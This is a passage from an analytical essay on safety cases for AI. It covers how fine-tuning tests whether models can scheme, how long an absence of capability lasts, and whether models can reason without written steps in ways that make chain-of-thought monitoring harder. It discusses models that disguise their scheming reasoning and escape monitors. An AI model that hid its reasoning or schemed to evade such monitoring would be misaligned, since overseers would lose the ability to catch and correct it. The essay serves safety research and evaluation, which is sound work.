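A model may fail a test only because nobody prompted it properly. Fine-tuning is a more thorough test because it changes the weights. Clymer and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of the task done correctly, the gold standard for inability arguments. They consider failure after this training strong evidence that the model cannot do the task, at least by the strategies in the examples. They regard a failure of reinforcement learning as weaker evidence, which makes sense because reinforcement learning stalls when every attempt fails.

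*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) shows how a safety case can use the test. The developer fine-tunes the model on a random half of the scheming tests and scores it on the other half, so that memorized answers don't help. In the paper's example, the model performs strongly on most tests that allow visible reasoning about scheming, and it has basic ability when it must disguise that reasoning. The planned deployment would let the model work without constant observation, so the developer has to drop the argument that the model is unable to scheme.

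Success after fine-tuning shows that the architecture can do the task, which refutes the modification claim. It doesn't necessarily refute the current claim, because the model may have learned the skill from the examples. This is less likely when the model needed few examples. If 50 are enough for a task that usually takes millions, the model probably had most of the skill already.

The value of a failure depends on how reliably fine-tuning works when success is possible. Let q be the probability, before the test, that the model could learn the task, and let r be the chance that fine-tuning succeeds if it could. After a failure, the probability that the model could learn the task is

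q(1 − r) / (1 − qr)

In the network with the exactly known limit, training succeeded in 74 of the 75 runs where a solution existed. If the probability q that a solution exists starts at 50%, one failure at that success rate lowers it to 1.3%. On nested brackets, the one design that ever succeeded did so with one seed in five. At that rate (r = 0.2), one failure lowers q from 50% only to 44%.

For a dangerous skill in a large model, r is unknown. A developer could estimate it by using the same fine-tuning method to teach the model harmless skills of similar difficulty that comparable models have already learned. The estimate would be only as reliable as the comparison, but without an estimate, the premise that fine-tuning reliably brings out abilities has little support.

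Even correct examples may not teach a model a task that it is able to learn. One transformer had seen thousands of correct products but still failed at four-digit multiplication until its training text included the working. By the usual reading of a fine-tuning test, that failure would have been strong evidence that the model could not learn the task. The restriction to "strategies in the examples" therefore matters, because examples that contain only answers may not convey a strategy.

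If no person or model has ever carried out a certain kind of attack, the developer has no demonstrations to fine-tune on, and a red team that wrote realistic ones might create a danger. The developer then has to fine-tune on proxy tasks and argue that a model that fails at them would also fail at the attack.

Attackers may also work harder than the tester did. They can combine the model with scaffolding, which is software that lets it plan, use tools and check its own work. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a red team probably won't find the best scaffolding for every task. They suggest arguing that improvements in scaffolding will be too small to matter, or tracking them and reassessing the system when they occur.

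### How long does the absence of a skill last?

A capacity limit lasts as long as the model's architecture, size and number of computation steps stay the same. Incomplete learning can end whenever someone changes the training, and in grokking it ends with no change except more training steps. A developer who can't tell which one is limiting a model should therefore plan for incomplete learning, because it can end sooner.

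If the weights, tools and prompts never change, the current claim can remain true for years. But Lee and colleagues note that companies often build products on models owned by someone else, who may update them without notice. Such a company's safety case could lapse without anyone there knowing.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A skill missing from ten checkpoints in a row may still appear in the eleventh. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly as models scale. Predicting from checkpoints that a skill will not appear carries this risk unless the developer knows why the skill is missing. Qwen3-4B went through a long flat stretch before it mastered its first Manufactoria puzzles, and checkpoints from that stretch would all have looked equally hopeless. Progress measures help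 only in part, because those that work best require knowing part of the solution in advance.

An earlier checkpoint that has the skill proves that the architecture can do the task, even if the final model no longer can. Developers who test only the finished model may miss this evidence, and further training might bring the skill back.

Developers can also act before a capability appears. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects such acceleration. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in its current models.

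Such a rule avoids the main weakness of inability arguments, because a company can't use today's model failing a test to postpone the decision when it already expects the next model to pass. But the rule depends on the company's forecasts, which outsiders can't easily check. A company under pressure to release a product might also persuade itself that the next model won't improve much.

### Reasoning without written steps

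Some safety arguments assume that a model can plan something complicated only by writing out the steps, where people or another model can read them. This is an inability claim: the model cannot do such planning in a single forward pass. Unlike most such claims, it has some theoretical support, from the TC⁰ limit on models with a fixed number of layers. But that limit does not establish how hard a planning problem a particular model can solve in one forward pass.

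Measurements suggest that this limit is further away than it seemed a year ago. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. AISI gave models math problems and did not let them write any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before.

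These times estimate difficulty and don't convert directly into steps of computation. A student may spend half an hour looking for an idea that the model recognizes at once, and the calculation that follows may be short. The result is therefore compatible with the theory, but it shows that a developer who had treated 6 minutes as roughly the limit for transformers would have been badly wrong.

Better pretraining seems to be one cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without written steps. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It equals e raised to the average loss per token, so lowering the pretraining loss also lowers perplexity. The paper also found that some architecture changes help.

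If more or better training lowers a model's perplexity without changing its architecture, and its unwritten reasoning improves as a result, then its earlier weakness was due to incomplete learning. But developers also lower perplexity by making models larger, and a larger model may have a higher capacity limit. A correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning across different models therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. Comparing checkpoints of one model would be more informative.

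GPT-6 Astra's result is particularly hard to interpret. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a post by draganover, mentions a press report that the model is a looped transformer, the design in which extra passes through the same layers improved arithmetic without adding weights. If the report is right, the jump from 6 to 40 minutes may be partly due to a higher capacity limit, so it doesn't show that earlier models could have done the same with better training.

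Looping also affects what the theory rules out. A model that always makes four passes, for example, still has a fixed depth, so the TC⁰ limit applies even though the model takes four times as many steps. If the number of passes can grow with the length of the question, the proof no longer applies. A safety case that refers to "models of this kind" would have to specify whether that includes looped models. Otherwise, the limit could stop applying to a successor because of a design change that users would never notice.

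The link with perplexity may still be useful for forecasting. Developers can predict pretraining loss fairly well, so if unwritten reasoning follows it closely, they could estimate how well the next model will reason without written steps. The LessWrong post calls on all the leading companies to publish how their base models' perplexity relates to the difficulty of the problems those models can solve without written steps, as OpenAI has done. Such a forecast would be most reliable for models with the same architecture as the earlier ones, and a switch to looping could make it inaccurate.

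### Is proof of permanent inability too much to ask?

A developer could reasonably object that nobody can prove a capability will never appear. The theorems that come closest apply to simplified networks or very long inputs, and they no longer hold once a model can write intermediate steps or run code. If regulators demanded such a proof, even developers with the safest models would fail, so the requirement wouldn't distinguish good safety cases from bad ones. Other industries don't demand it either. Clymer and colleagues note that nuclear operators, for example, have to renew their certifications.

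The objection is correct about permanent proof, but it doesn't justify leaving the time limit out. A developer can instead claim that a model will remain unable to do a task until a certain date, keep a margin between the model's ability and the dangerous level, and test again before the date arrives. How large the margin must be depends on how fast the ability is growing. If it doubles every d months and the next test is t months away, the dangerous level should be at least

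2^(t/d)

times the present one. With a doubling time of three months and a test every six months, that is a factor of four.

This calculation assumes steady growth, the assumption that has failed most often. Suppose a developer had judged that reasoning without written steps becomes dangerous at the level of 20-minute problems. When the best tested models managed 6 minutes, the margin would have been more than a factor of three, but GPT-6 Astra would have reached twice that limit. AISI has had similar experiences. It was surprised by Zero Energy, and its paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties it tracks in new models changed faster than anticipated.

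Developers should repeat capability tests after changes to the system as well as on a schedule. A new model, a round of fine-tuning, a large increase in training, a higher limit on reasoning length or a new tool can each give the system a capability it lacked, and the developer knows about most of these changes in advance. During a long training run, the developer could test checkpoints at intervals of compute short enough to catch a sudden gain soon after it appears.

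Outside review also has to finish while the claim is still valid. Barrett and colleagues needed three months for one round of comments on one safety case, so a similar review of a claim valid for three months would finish just as the claim expired. A standing group of auditors with access to the developer's results could work faster. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors monitor safety cases continuously and revoke certification when new evidence undermines them. They also propose a "risk case", in which someone argues the opposite side. For an inability claim, this could include a serious attempt to train the missing skill, with a budget similar to what an attacker might have.

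Retesting only helps if the developer can respond to the result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or restrict its tools. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and other people can apply fine-tuning methods that didn't exist when the developer wrote the safety case. A claim limited to six months is of little use for such a release. The modification claim would have to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy, and current evidence can rarely support that unless the model is far below the dangerous level.

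Even careful retesting only postpones the problem for companies that keep building stronger models. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) expects inability arguments to fail eventually for sufficiently advanced systems, because they work only while a system's capabilities stay below some threshold. The developer then needs another argument, such as that outside controls would stop the harm or that the model is trustworthy and would not cause it. Google DeepMind's researchers plan to rely on monitoring the chain of thought when their inability case no longer holds. This monitoring works best if models can't do the dangerous reasoning without writing it down, so the developer would have to set a time limit and a margin for that claim as well.
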